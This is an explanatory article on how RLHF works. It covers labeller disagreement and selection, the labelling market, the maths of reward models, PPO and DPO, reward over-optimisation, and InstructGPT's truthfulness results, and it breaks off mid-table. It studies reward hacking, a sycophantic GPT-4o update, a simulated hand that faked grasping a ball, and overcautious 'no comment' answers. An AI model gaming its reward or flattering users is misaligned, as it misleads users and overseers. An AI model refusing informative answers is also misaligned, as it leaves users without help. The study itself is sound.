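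It also assumes that every pair is equally hard to judge, which is certainly false. If everyone agreed on 46 per cent of pairs and opinion were evenly split on the other 54 per cent, two labellers would agree 73 per cent of the time, because they would agree by chance on half of the divisive pairs. The best predictor would also be right only 73 per cent of the time. The true ceiling therefore lies between 73 and 84 per cent.

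Research on text classification confirms that some texts are much harder to label than others. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared labels from 13 language models with people's labels for the same texts. In the studies where people agreed with each other relatively well, the models agreed with a further person about 89 per cent of the time on clear texts and 66 per cent on ambiguous ones. If preferences vary in the same way, the ceiling on accuracy for InstructGPT's reward models was well below 84 per cent. They predicted their own labellers' choices about 72 per cent of the time, so they may have had little room to improve.

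A predictor at the ceiling may not be making mistakes, because it could match the majority's preference on every pair and still be scored wrong whenever a labeller is in the minority.

To save money, OpenAI collected only one label per comparison in most cases. A response that nine out of ten people would prefer therefore looked the same in the data as one that six out of ten would prefer. Under the simple model above, about one label in six went against the majority. The reward model could average out some of these minority labels by learning from many similar comparisons, but the researchers couldn't see which prompts divided people.

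Some labellers have no settled view, so a second opinion wouldn't always reveal what people want. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research in which people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Other people form a preference on the spot, and it changes with the question's wording. Labellers can also understand the question differently, so that "helpful" means informative to one, comforting to another and practical to a third. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that labellers probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They worry more about judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

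When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from a set of existing harm ratings, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The excluded raters may still have had real opinions, since someone can be inconsistent because they see merit on both sides.

### Whose preferences does the model learn?

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that, besides the labellers' preferences, "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Customers also had an influence because they supplied the prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI picked these customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, so the selection favoured people in its network.

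*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three jobs that labellers might be doing. They might apply the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider. They might provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they might have some authority of their own, as representatives of the public, to decide how the model behaves.

The right labellers depend on the role they are given. A developer who wants its own judgement applied should select labellers who agree with it, as OpenAI did. It needs doctors for evidence about medicine, and a cross-section of the public for evidence about what the public finds offensive. Labellers with authority would also have to be representative, and the developer couldn't overrule them whenever it disagreed. Coyne recommends having different people judge different qualities.

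Coyne puts Anthropic's early work in the second category. Bai and colleagues mostly let their crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and didn't select them for agreement. OpenAI's approach was more controlled, but an instruction to check that responses are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" doesn't specify whether labellers should apply company policy, public opinion or their own conscience. Coyne thinks this ambiguity may partly explain why labellers often disagree. A company could also present its own decisions as the public's and so avoid responsibility for them.

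Research with larger and more varied groups shows how much the choice of raters can matter. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants first filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from an AI model. The researchers then asked each of them to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message. Without being told what counted as a good answer, participants rated each one on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued with the model they had rated highest.

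People in the survey largely agreed that factual accuracy was important, giving it an average score between 86 and 89 out of 100. Their answers varied widely on whether a model should reflect their values, with an average of 54. So developers probably have broad support for rewarding accuracy, but not for rewarding a particular moral outlook.

Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of models changed depending on who judged them. One version of Meta's Llama fell seven places when they counted only participants in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places when they counted only those in Africa. But rankings also shifted between random samples of 100 people, so some of the regional differences may be noise.

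Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting different groups choose one model for everybody. When only men chose, the rest of the population tended to be less satisfied. A panel of 100 white Americans chose a slightly better model for the US population on average than a representative panel of 100 did, but a worse one for non-white Americans.

No model was the favourite of a majority. In the US sample, the most popular model would be a participant's first choice 45 per cent of the time when shown with three others, well above the 25 per cent expected by chance. PRISM has its own biases, as its participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

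Age may affect people's preferences between models more than politics or ethnicity, which are discussed more often. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to two models at once and compare them. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 or over. InstructGPT's surveyed labellers were young, so their preferences may not match those of older people. The researchers work for Prolific, which is paid to supply study participants and so benefits if developers believe they need more varied ones.

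The same participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65 per cent of the time, but only 10 per cent of the time when choosing an overall winner. The models may have been similarly trustworthy, or an ordinary conversation may give people little chance to find out. Either way, an overall preference may contain little information about trustworthiness.

Group averages also hide disagreement within groups. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses as 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as about 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did. But agreement about toxicity was low within each group the researchers checked, at 0.33 to 0.44,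 where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Adding more women or conservatives to a labelling team would change the average rating, but it wouldn't give the model a single women's or conservatives' view to learn.

Ali and colleagues report that raters disagreed on 85 per cent of items. However, the researchers counted any difference on a five-point scale as disagreement, such as one rater giving a 4 and another a 5. More importantly, models trained on different groups' ratings differed by 3 to 5 percentage points on toxicity or emotional awareness.

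Even a perfectly representative group of labellers can choose only from the responses it sees. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model offers four secular answers, religious labellers cannot express their preference.

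Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday prompt, participants chose among four responses, including ones written to reflect opposing values, such as traditional and secular outlooks. Preferences varied widely in every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, whose answers in English matched only 41 per cent of the human preferences and leaned heavily towards secular values and individual self-expression. The 41 per cent figure is approximate because an AI judge classified the models' answers, and it was right 80 to 91 per cent of the time on examples with known labels.

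A simple remedy is to tell a single model to write four responses that reflect diverse values. When Zhang and colleagues did this, the resulting sets covered far more of the range. Training on comparisons of these responses taught models to adopt any of the value outlooks tested, while training on comparisons of ordinary responses, even from 21 different models, barely changed their behaviour. An AI judge supplied the preferences in this experiment too, so the researchers could change the responses while keeping the "labeller" constant.

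Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect a new dataset, Community Alignment. It differs from earlier ones in how many people judged the same prompt:

| Data | People | How the developers chose them | People judging each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 | Screening, largely for agreement with researchers | Usually one |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | 115 | Mainly the quality and variety of their conversations | One |
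| PRISM | 1,500 | Spread across regions, with census-matched samples in the US and Britain | One |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Hired in five countries, with a subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | At least ten for 2,582 of the prompts |

A varied group of labellers may still reward uniform answers. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), readers from several cultures compared morals written for a story. They preferred human-written morals from their own culture to those from other cultures, but they liked AI-written morals even more, although these varied less across languages than the human-written ones. A developer who simply followed these preferences would lose some of the cultural differences that the readers valued.

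### The market for labellers in 2026

Developers now pay for much more specialised judgement than InstructGPT's labellers could give. PRISM's participants earned £9 an hour and Community Alignment's between $28 and $90. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that by October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys to teach and grade models. That rate is for a scarce skill, and most labellers certainly earn less.

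The work has changed along with the pay, and developers now also pay professionals to write the criteria for rubric rewards, such as what makes a financial analysis good. 凤凰网's Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026) describes how this works at Mercor, one of the largest suppliers. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

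The feature follows a writer, given the pseudonym Katya, who had lost her content-marketing work to AI. After an interview with an AI recruiter, she joined several hundred people writing sample prompts, ideal answers and long lists of criteria. Each task took hours. Managers referred to the developer only as "the client". Mercor paused the project two days after she started and later cancelled it. She then took another job rating conversations between a chatbot and its users, many of whom seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English.

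Katya's situation seems fairly typical. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with a second job and recent graduates with advanced degrees among those who do this work. They are far more qualified than a general crowd, but they are not a random sample of their professions, since a lawyer with plenty of clients, for example, has less reason to apply.

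The secrecy affects the quality of the data, because labellers who don't know who the client is have to rely on written instructions and on managers at the supplier, who may not be able to answer their questions. InstructGPT's labellers knew whose judgement they were supposed to apply and could ask the researchers directly.

*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises a report by the news site The Information, based on a financial document. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than a year earlier, and about 91 per cent of it came from developers of AI models. It pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be about $400 million for the half-year. To prepare for a time when developers need fewer human judgements, Mercor announced in July that it was buying a company that builds simulated software environments,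 where a model can learn by completing tasks.

Lambert, describing the market from the buyer's side, says suppliers have more demand than they can meet. They favour large or famous clients and often discount the first batches to attract new customers. Buyers must reserve labellers for mathematics or coding weeks ahead, then agree on detailed instructions with the supplier. They expect to discard more of the early batches, while both sides are still working out what they want, and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week of a six-week contract, though it doesn't always. Some suppliers delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action, and Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that no final model used. Standard contracts often forbid buyers from publishing the data, which helps explain why outsiders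 know so little about current labellers.

Labellers increasingly use AI in their work, sometimes because the developer wants them to. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people who used a language model to check facts and supply background knowledge labelled more reliably than people without one, particularly on questions with an objective answer. Using a model is probably an improvement for such questions, but on questions of taste or values its opinion may influence the labeller's, and the data would then overstate how many people share that opinion.

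Unauthorised use is a bigger problem. If a labeller asks a chatbot which response is better, the developer pays for a person's preference but gets a model's. There seems to be no reliable public estimate of how often this happens. Mercor made Katya install monitoring software on her computer, which might catch some of it but wouldn't detect a labeller using a chatbot on a phone.

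## How do demonstrations and rankings become a trained model?

Labellers produce two datasets, one of prompts with demonstrations and one of prompts with ranked responses. Developers use each dataset to define a loss, a number that gets smaller as the model's predictions get closer to what the labellers wrote or chose. Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to lower the loss.

### Imitating the demonstrations

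A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the loss for a demonstration adds up how improbable each of its tokens was under the model:

loss = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the demonstration's t-th token, and π is the probability the model gave that token. Logarithms in this section are natural. A token given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one given 0.9 adds 0.11. The prompt provides context, but its tokens don't count toward the loss.

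*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that this loss ignores how serious an error is. Suppose a demonstration says that astronauts "flew" to the moon, and two models each give that word a probability of 0.2. If one model puts the remaining probability on "travelled" and the other on "swam", both incur the same loss for that word.

That may explain an odd finding from InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 epochs, or passes through the demonstrations. The loss on demonstrations held back for validation began to rise after the first pass, which is normally a sign of overfitting and a reason to stop. They continued because the reward model's scores and people's ratings kept improving, and they used the reward model's scores to choose the final version. The validation loss measures how well a model predicts one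 labeller's exact words. It can rise sharply when a model becomes overconfident about wording, even while its answers get better.

Ouyang and colleagues used the 16-epoch models mainly as a baseline. They started reinforcement learning from a separate model, which they had fine-tuned for two epochs with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in.

### Turning rankings into scores

A reward model is a language model with a different last layer, which outputs a single score instead of probabilities for the next token. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the researchers used it for policies of every size. A version with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable and the next stage would have required much more compute.

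Labellers supply an order, so the developers need a formula that connects two scores to the chance that a person prefers one response. They use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a positive strength and assumes that a response wins in proportion to its share of the pair's total. A response with strength 3 therefore beats one with strength 1 three times out of four. A reward model's score r can be any number, including a negative one, so the strength is exp(r), which is always positive:

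P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives:

P(A beats B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training looks for the scores that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising this loss:

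loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

| Gap between the scores | Predicted chance that the higher-scored response wins | Loss if it wins | Loss if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

A large gap lowers the loss only slightly when the prediction is right but raises it a lot when the prediction is wrong, which discourages overconfidence. If 73 per cent of labellers prefer response A, the average loss is 0.69 for a gap of 0, 0.58 for a gap of 1 and 0.86 for a gap of 3.

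So the gap reflects how reliably people prefer one response, which can be quite different from how much better it is. If two answers are identical except that one corrects an obvious spelling mistake, nearly everyone will prefer the corrected one, and the reward model should learn a large gap. If the correction is instead to a date that few labellers know, the vote will be close to even and the gap close to zero, although this correction matters more.

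The loss also stays the same if the reward model adds 5 to the score of every response to a prompt. A score therefore has no absolute meaning, so Ouyang and colleagues set a zero point by shifting the scores until the labellers' demonstrations averaged 0.

### Why 36 comparisons stay together

A labeller who ranks nine responses produces 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled the comparisons from all the prompts into one set, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Each response appears in eight of the 36 comparisons, so one pass through the shuffled set trained the model on each response eight times.

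The researchers solved this by treating all of a prompt's comparisons as one training example and averaging the losses. The reward model then scores each of the nine responses once, and subtracting these scores gives the differences for all 36 pairs. This took much less computation and made the model more accurate on new comparisons. Averaging also gives a prompt with nine ranked responses the same weight as one with four. The researchers dropped ties, so the reward model had no examples of two responses that a labeller considered equally good.

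### How accurate the reward model was

To test whether the reward model could predict the preferences of labellers it had not been trained on, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups. They trained on four groups and tested on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been held out once. The reward models predicted 72.4 ± 0.4 per cent of the training groups' choices and 69.6 ± 0.9 per cent of the held-out group's.

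The drop of about 3 points is small, so most of what the reward models learned applied to other labellers too. But all five groups came from the same team, which OpenAI had screened largely for agreement with its researchers, so the test doesn't show how well the scores would predict the choices of people who had not passed that screening. The 72.4 per cent figure is close to the lower estimate of what any predictor could achieve, given how often the labellers disagreed.

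Accuracy on existing comparisons is also an incomplete test of a reward model, because the next stage searches for responses with high scores, and some of those will be unlike anything the labellers ranked.

### Training against the score

The reinforcement learning stage tries to maximise the average, over the policy's responses to customers' prompts, of:

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)]

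- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes exactly that response.
- π_SFT(y | x) is the probability that the fine-tuned starting model would have written it.
- β sets the strength of the penalty. InstructGPT used 0.02.

The final InstructGPT models had an additional term for predicting GPT-3's original training text, to reduce the alignment tax.

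Suppose a response scores 1.5 and the logarithm of the ratio is 20. The penalty is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, which leaves a net reward of 1.1. A log-ratio of 20 means that the policy is nearly 500 million times as likely as the starting model to write this exact response. A 100-token response reaches that ratio if each token is about 22 per cent more likely. If another response scores 1.8 with a log-ratio of 60, the penalty is 1.2 and the net reward is only 0.6, so it earns less than the first response despite its higher score.

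The average of the log-ratio over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives the KL penalty its name. This average is never negative, although the log-ratio for a single response can be. Stiennon and colleagues write that the penalty encourages the policy to keep trying varied responses instead of settling on one kind, and that it keeps those responses similar to the ones the reward model was trained on.

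The algorithm, PPO, compares each reward with a prediction from a fourth model, the value function, which estimates the reward while the response is still incomplete. PPO makes the response's tokens more likely if the actual reward is higher than predicted, and less likely if it is lower. It also limits how far one update can go. With InstructGPT's setting, an update gained nothing from making a token more than 20 per cent more likely than before. The full run used 256,000 responses to about 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight per prompt, in 500 batches.

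### Over-optimisation

If training could fully maximise the objective, the resulting policy would multiply the starting model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. When β is small, even small differences in the score r have a large effect on these probabilities.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses an example with three possible answers to one prompt. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The starting model writes each of the first two 49 per cent of the time and the worst one 2 per cent of the time. However, the worst answer has some irrelevant feature that the reward model scores highly. With invented scores of 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, the ideal policy would be:

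| β | Best answer | Middling answer | Worst answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.47 |

Mild optimisation helps because the reward model scores the two common answers correctly. Strong optimisation leads to the worst answer, which the reward model mistakenly scores too highly. The reward model would still look fairly accurate in an ordinary test, because the worst answer rarely appears there.

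This pattern, in which the score keeps rising while true quality peaks and then falls, is called over-optimisation. In *Lecture 9* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting. A policy that overfits does badly on new prompts, whereas an over-optimised policy can get excellent scores on them, but those scores no longer correspond to what people want. As Stiennon and colleagues trained summarising models harder against one reward model, people's preference for the summaries rose and then fell, until higher predicted preference went with lower actual preference.

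Asking people to judge every stage of many training runs would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They called this the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of them. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

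The gold score rose and then fell, both with PPO and with a simpler method called best-of-n, which writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gains in gold score closely followed two formulas:

Best-of-n: gain = d(a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b × log d)

The constant a sets how quickly quality improves at first, and b sets how strongly the errors accumulate. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = a/(2b), so halving b doubles both that distance and the largest possible gain. Larger reward models had smaller values of b. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

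Gao and colleagues describe two ways a reward model's score can mislead. The first is random error. If the errors vary as much as true quality does, only half of any improvement in the score is real, because picking high-scoring responses also picks those overrated by chance. Random error makes quality rise more slowly than the score, but it can't make quality fall. The second arises when the policy produces responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, where a pattern such as "longer answers are better" no longer holds. The researchers think this is the main reason quality falls. In other experiments on InstructGPT's prompts, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

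Policies trained with and without the KL penalty had about the same gold score at any given distance from the starting model. The penalty only made the policy stop moving away from that model sooner, much as ending training early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds generally, the penalty limits how far the policy can exploit the reward model's errors but does not correct them.

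### More comparisons, or newer ones

Since more data delays the peak, a developer might want to know how far a given number of comparisons allows the policy to move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give an answer that Gao and colleagues had not found. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as:

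√(min{log M, K})

The reasoning starts from the best of N random draws from a bell curve, which is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. Each further improvement therefore requires many times more draws. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, which limits how good a response the data can identify. A KL budget of K similarly limits how selective the policy can be. The lower of these two limits determines the gain, so K should grow in step with log M. A smaller K wastes data, and a larger one means the policy can exploit the reward model's errors.

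A reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons, then measured the best gain each could produce on new prompts. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this gain, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M. Log M explained almost as much, at 99.0 per cent, but √(log M) fitted better for the larger reward models.

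Both versions imply steeply diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40 per cent. But no people were involved, and the "policies" only selected or reweighted responses that a fixed model had already written. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so log M indicates how the KL budget for PPO should grow, but not how large it should be.

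The other option is to collect new comparisons on the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds b × d × log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining slows over-optimisation but helps less with each round.

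*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that retraining the reward model can even make its errors worse. The policy's responses become the next reward model's training data, so a policy that exploits an error also influences whether the next reward model will correct it. Ordinary PPO does not account for this influence. In a simulation with a known true answer, the policy first approached the answer and then drifted away, despite constant retraining. The drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality accurately.

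Their proposed remedy lowers the reward for responses that the reward model seems to overrate. They tried it on a language model with 1 billion parameters, using another model in place of human judges. The corrected version won 242 comparisons against ordinary retraining, lost 201 and tied 374. A version with direct access to the judge's preferences won 440 and lost 256, but a developer wouldn't have that access. Both comparisons were with ordinary retraining, so they don't show that retraining is worse than keeping the old reward model. For now the evidence favours retraining, provided the reward model is large enough to learn from the new data.

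### Direct preference optimisation

PPO uses four models at once: the policy, the starting model, the reward model and the value function. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to train on comparisons with only the first two.

Their method, DPO, uses the formula for the ideal policy in reverse. If the ideal policy is the starting model's probabilities multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled, then anyone who knows the policy can work out the scores:

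r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Here π_ref is the starting model, usually the one from SFT, and Z(x) is the number that does the rescaling. Computing Z(x) would mean adding up every possible response to the prompt, which is hopeless. But Z(x) is the same for both responses in a comparison, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between their scores, so it cancels. Putting the result into the reward model's loss gives:

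loss = −log σ(β log[π(winner) / π_ref(winner)] − β log[π(loser) / π_ref(loser)])

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the winner's log-probability by 4 relative to the starting model and lowered the loser's by 6. Multiplying these changes by β gives implied scores of 0.4 and −0.6, a gap of 1, so the loss is 0.31. A reward model with the same gap would have the same loss, so the policy now serves as its own reward model. Because the loss depends only on the gap, it can also fall when both responses become less likely, provided the loser's log-probability falls further.

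DPO removes the separate reward model, the value function and the need to generate new responses during training. It keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, and β still controls the pull towards the starting model. Each update depends most on the pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method without this weighting, the model could degenerate.

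The researchers tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO. In direct comparisons, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 per cent of the time. For conversation, the researchers couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to beat Pythia-2.8B, the base model for their DPO version, so they used best-of-128 as a stand-in for PPO. The results show that DPO performs well for the compute it needs, but they are weak evidence that it beats a well-tuned PPO system.

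Over-optimisation also occurs in DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The original form of DPO also trains on a fixed set of responses, which become less like the policy's own as training continues. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) describes a variant that stays closer to the starting model when β is small, though its tests used a reward model as the judge. DPO remains popular because it is simple. According to Lambert, the open recipes for Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 all use it.

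### What a ranking leaves out

PPO and DPO both start from a labeller's ranking of one response above another. The loss does not include the labeller's reason. Suppose two labellers prefer the same explanation of the moon landing, one because it is accurate and the other because it is short. Their comparisons are identical, so the reward model can learn to score accuracy, brevity or anything else the winning responses have in common.

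The loss also doesn't depend on whether either response was true, so the winner's score goes up even when both are false. InstructGPT's labellers did mark whether responses contained hallucinations, but the reward model's loss used only the rankings. The reward model gives a single score to the whole response, so a long and helpful answer with one invented date can earn a high reward. Training then makes the whole answer, including the date, more likely.

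Experiments with gold reward models can't detect this problem, because they measure the gap between a reward model and the judge it imitates, and the judge is right by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a second gap, between the judge's choices and what people want. They mention an early robot experiment by Christiano and colleagues, in which a simulated hand learned from human feedback to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball.

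OpenAI had a similar problem with a real product in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o after three days because the model was validating almost anything users told it. According to Lambert, the training included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well on standard tests, and users in trials preferred it. Some expert testers said it felt off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release. A more accurate reward model wouldn't have helped much, because it would have predicted the same approval.

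## Do models trained on human feedback make fewer false statements?

RLHF doesn't check responses against the facts, but it can make a model more truthful if labellers usually prefer true answers. InstructGPT made fewer false statements than GPT-3 on both of Ouyang and colleagues' tests. On questions about common misconceptions, the improvement appeared only in models trained with reinforcement learning. On tasks with a supplied text, however, the model trained only to imitate demonstrations made up the least information.

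Neither test covers obscure facts, such as the title of a little-known dissertation. Later research suggests that fine-tuning can make a model more likely to make up such details.

### Questions about common misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. Some people would get these questions wrong because they believe a myth, a superstition or a conspiracy theory. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. It also answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack and that the US government caused the 9/11 attacks.

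Lin and colleagues call these answers imitative falsehoods. A base model learns to predict what people write. People often write that broken mirrors bring bad luck, so a model that predicts text better may repeat the myth more often. The smallest GPT-3 model's full answer was "You smash a mirror." Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones.

To check whether the phrasing of the questions caused this result, the researchers changed one to three words in each. For example, GPT-3 had said that broomsticks can be used for flying, and the altered question asked what mops can be used for. Larger models did better than smaller ones on the altered questions.

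An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. "I have no comment" therefore counts as truthful even when the model could have given the right answer, and a model that gave this reply to all 817 questions would get a perfect score. For this reason, Lin and colleagues also record whether each answer is informative. The most useful figure is the share of answers that are both truthful and informative.

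A model's truthfulness can rise much more than the share of its answers that are both truthful and informative. When the prompt opened with a standard set of six trivia questions and answers, the largest GPT-3 model was truthful 20 per cent of the time, and both truthful and informative 18 per cent of the time. An instruction to research each answer carefully and avoid common myths raised its truthfulness to 58 per cent, but only 21 per cent of its answers were both. A person with internet access and about two minutes per question scored 94 and 87 per cent on the same two measures.

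### InstructGPT's results on TruthfulQA

Ouyang and colleagues ran the test with three kinds of opening: the standard set of trivia questions, an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, and the instruction followed by the questions. Two language models fine-tuned as judges produced the percentages below for the models with 175 billion parameters. "Told to be careful" means that the model received both the instruction and the questions:

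| Model | True | True and informative | True, when told to be careful | True and informative, when told to be careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28% | 25% | 44% | 24% |
| SFT | 52% | 27% | 85% | 21% |
| PPO | 76% | 75% | 94% | 59% |
| PPO-ptx | 71% | 69% | 61% | 32% |

Ouyang and colleagues normally use "InstructGPT" to mean PPO-ptx, the version trained with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in. By this measure, PPO-ptx gave true and informative answers nearly three times as often as GPT-3.

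The real improvement was smaller, because the automatic scores overstated the gains of the PPO models. Ouyang and colleagues credit Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the test's creators, with pointing this out, but don't explain why it happened. One possible reason is that the judge of informativeness was strongly biased towards long answers, as Lin and colleagues had found. If reinforcement learning made the answers longer, it would have raised their scores even when they contained no more useful information.

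OpenAI gave lower figures in its announcement: 22 per cent for GPT-3, 21 per cent for the SFT model and 41 per cent for InstructGPT. These are probably human ratings, although OpenAI didn't specify. They are far from the automatic scores, but they fit the paper's statement that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. That is a substantial improvement, but most of InstructGPT's answers were still false, uninformative or both.

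The way the questions were chosen explains little of the improvement over GPT-3. Lin and colleagues wrote 437 of them by trying questions on GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently got right, which gave an advantage to any model that made different mistakes. When Ouyang and colleagues looked only at the other 380, the improvement shrank by just a couple of percentage points.

The smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, was an exception, as human judges found it slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Yet labellers preferred its answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A model can therefore become much more popular with labellers without becoming more truthful.

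Mixing in GPT-3's original training text may be part of the reason. On the automatic measure, PPO without this text gave more true and informative answers at every size:

| Parameters | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 52% | 29% |
| 6 billion | 57% | 46% |
| 175 billion | 75% | 69% |

The model had learned the misconceptions from its original training text, which came mostly from the internet, so more training on that text could have strengthened them again. This is only a guess, because Ouyang and colleagues didn't test it and the judges were unreliable for these models in particular.

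When told to be careful, the PPO models tended to give true but uninformative answers. The most extreme case was the 6-billion-parameter PPO model when it received the instruction without the trivia questions. Its answers were true 93 per cent of the time, but only 19 per cent were both true and informative, so about three-quarters were true but uninformative. Ouyang and colleagues reasonably count such answers as better than confident falsehoods, which GPT-3 gave more often, but neither helps a user who wants to know whether coughing stops a heart attack.

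The largest PPO-ptx model behaved differently. On the automatic measure, its truthfulness fell from 71 to 61 per cent when the instruction came before the trivia questions, but rose to 82 per cent when the instruction came without them. Ouyang and colleagues don't explain this, but it suggests that the model's caution depended heavily on the format of the prompt.

### Inventing details about a supplied text

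The other test used customers' closed-domain prompts, such as requests to summarise an article. Labellers marked whether each response contained information that wasn't in the supplied text. The announcement gives results for the same three models on both tests:

| Model | TruthfulQA answers that were true and informative | Closed-domain answers with invented content |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 22% | 41% |
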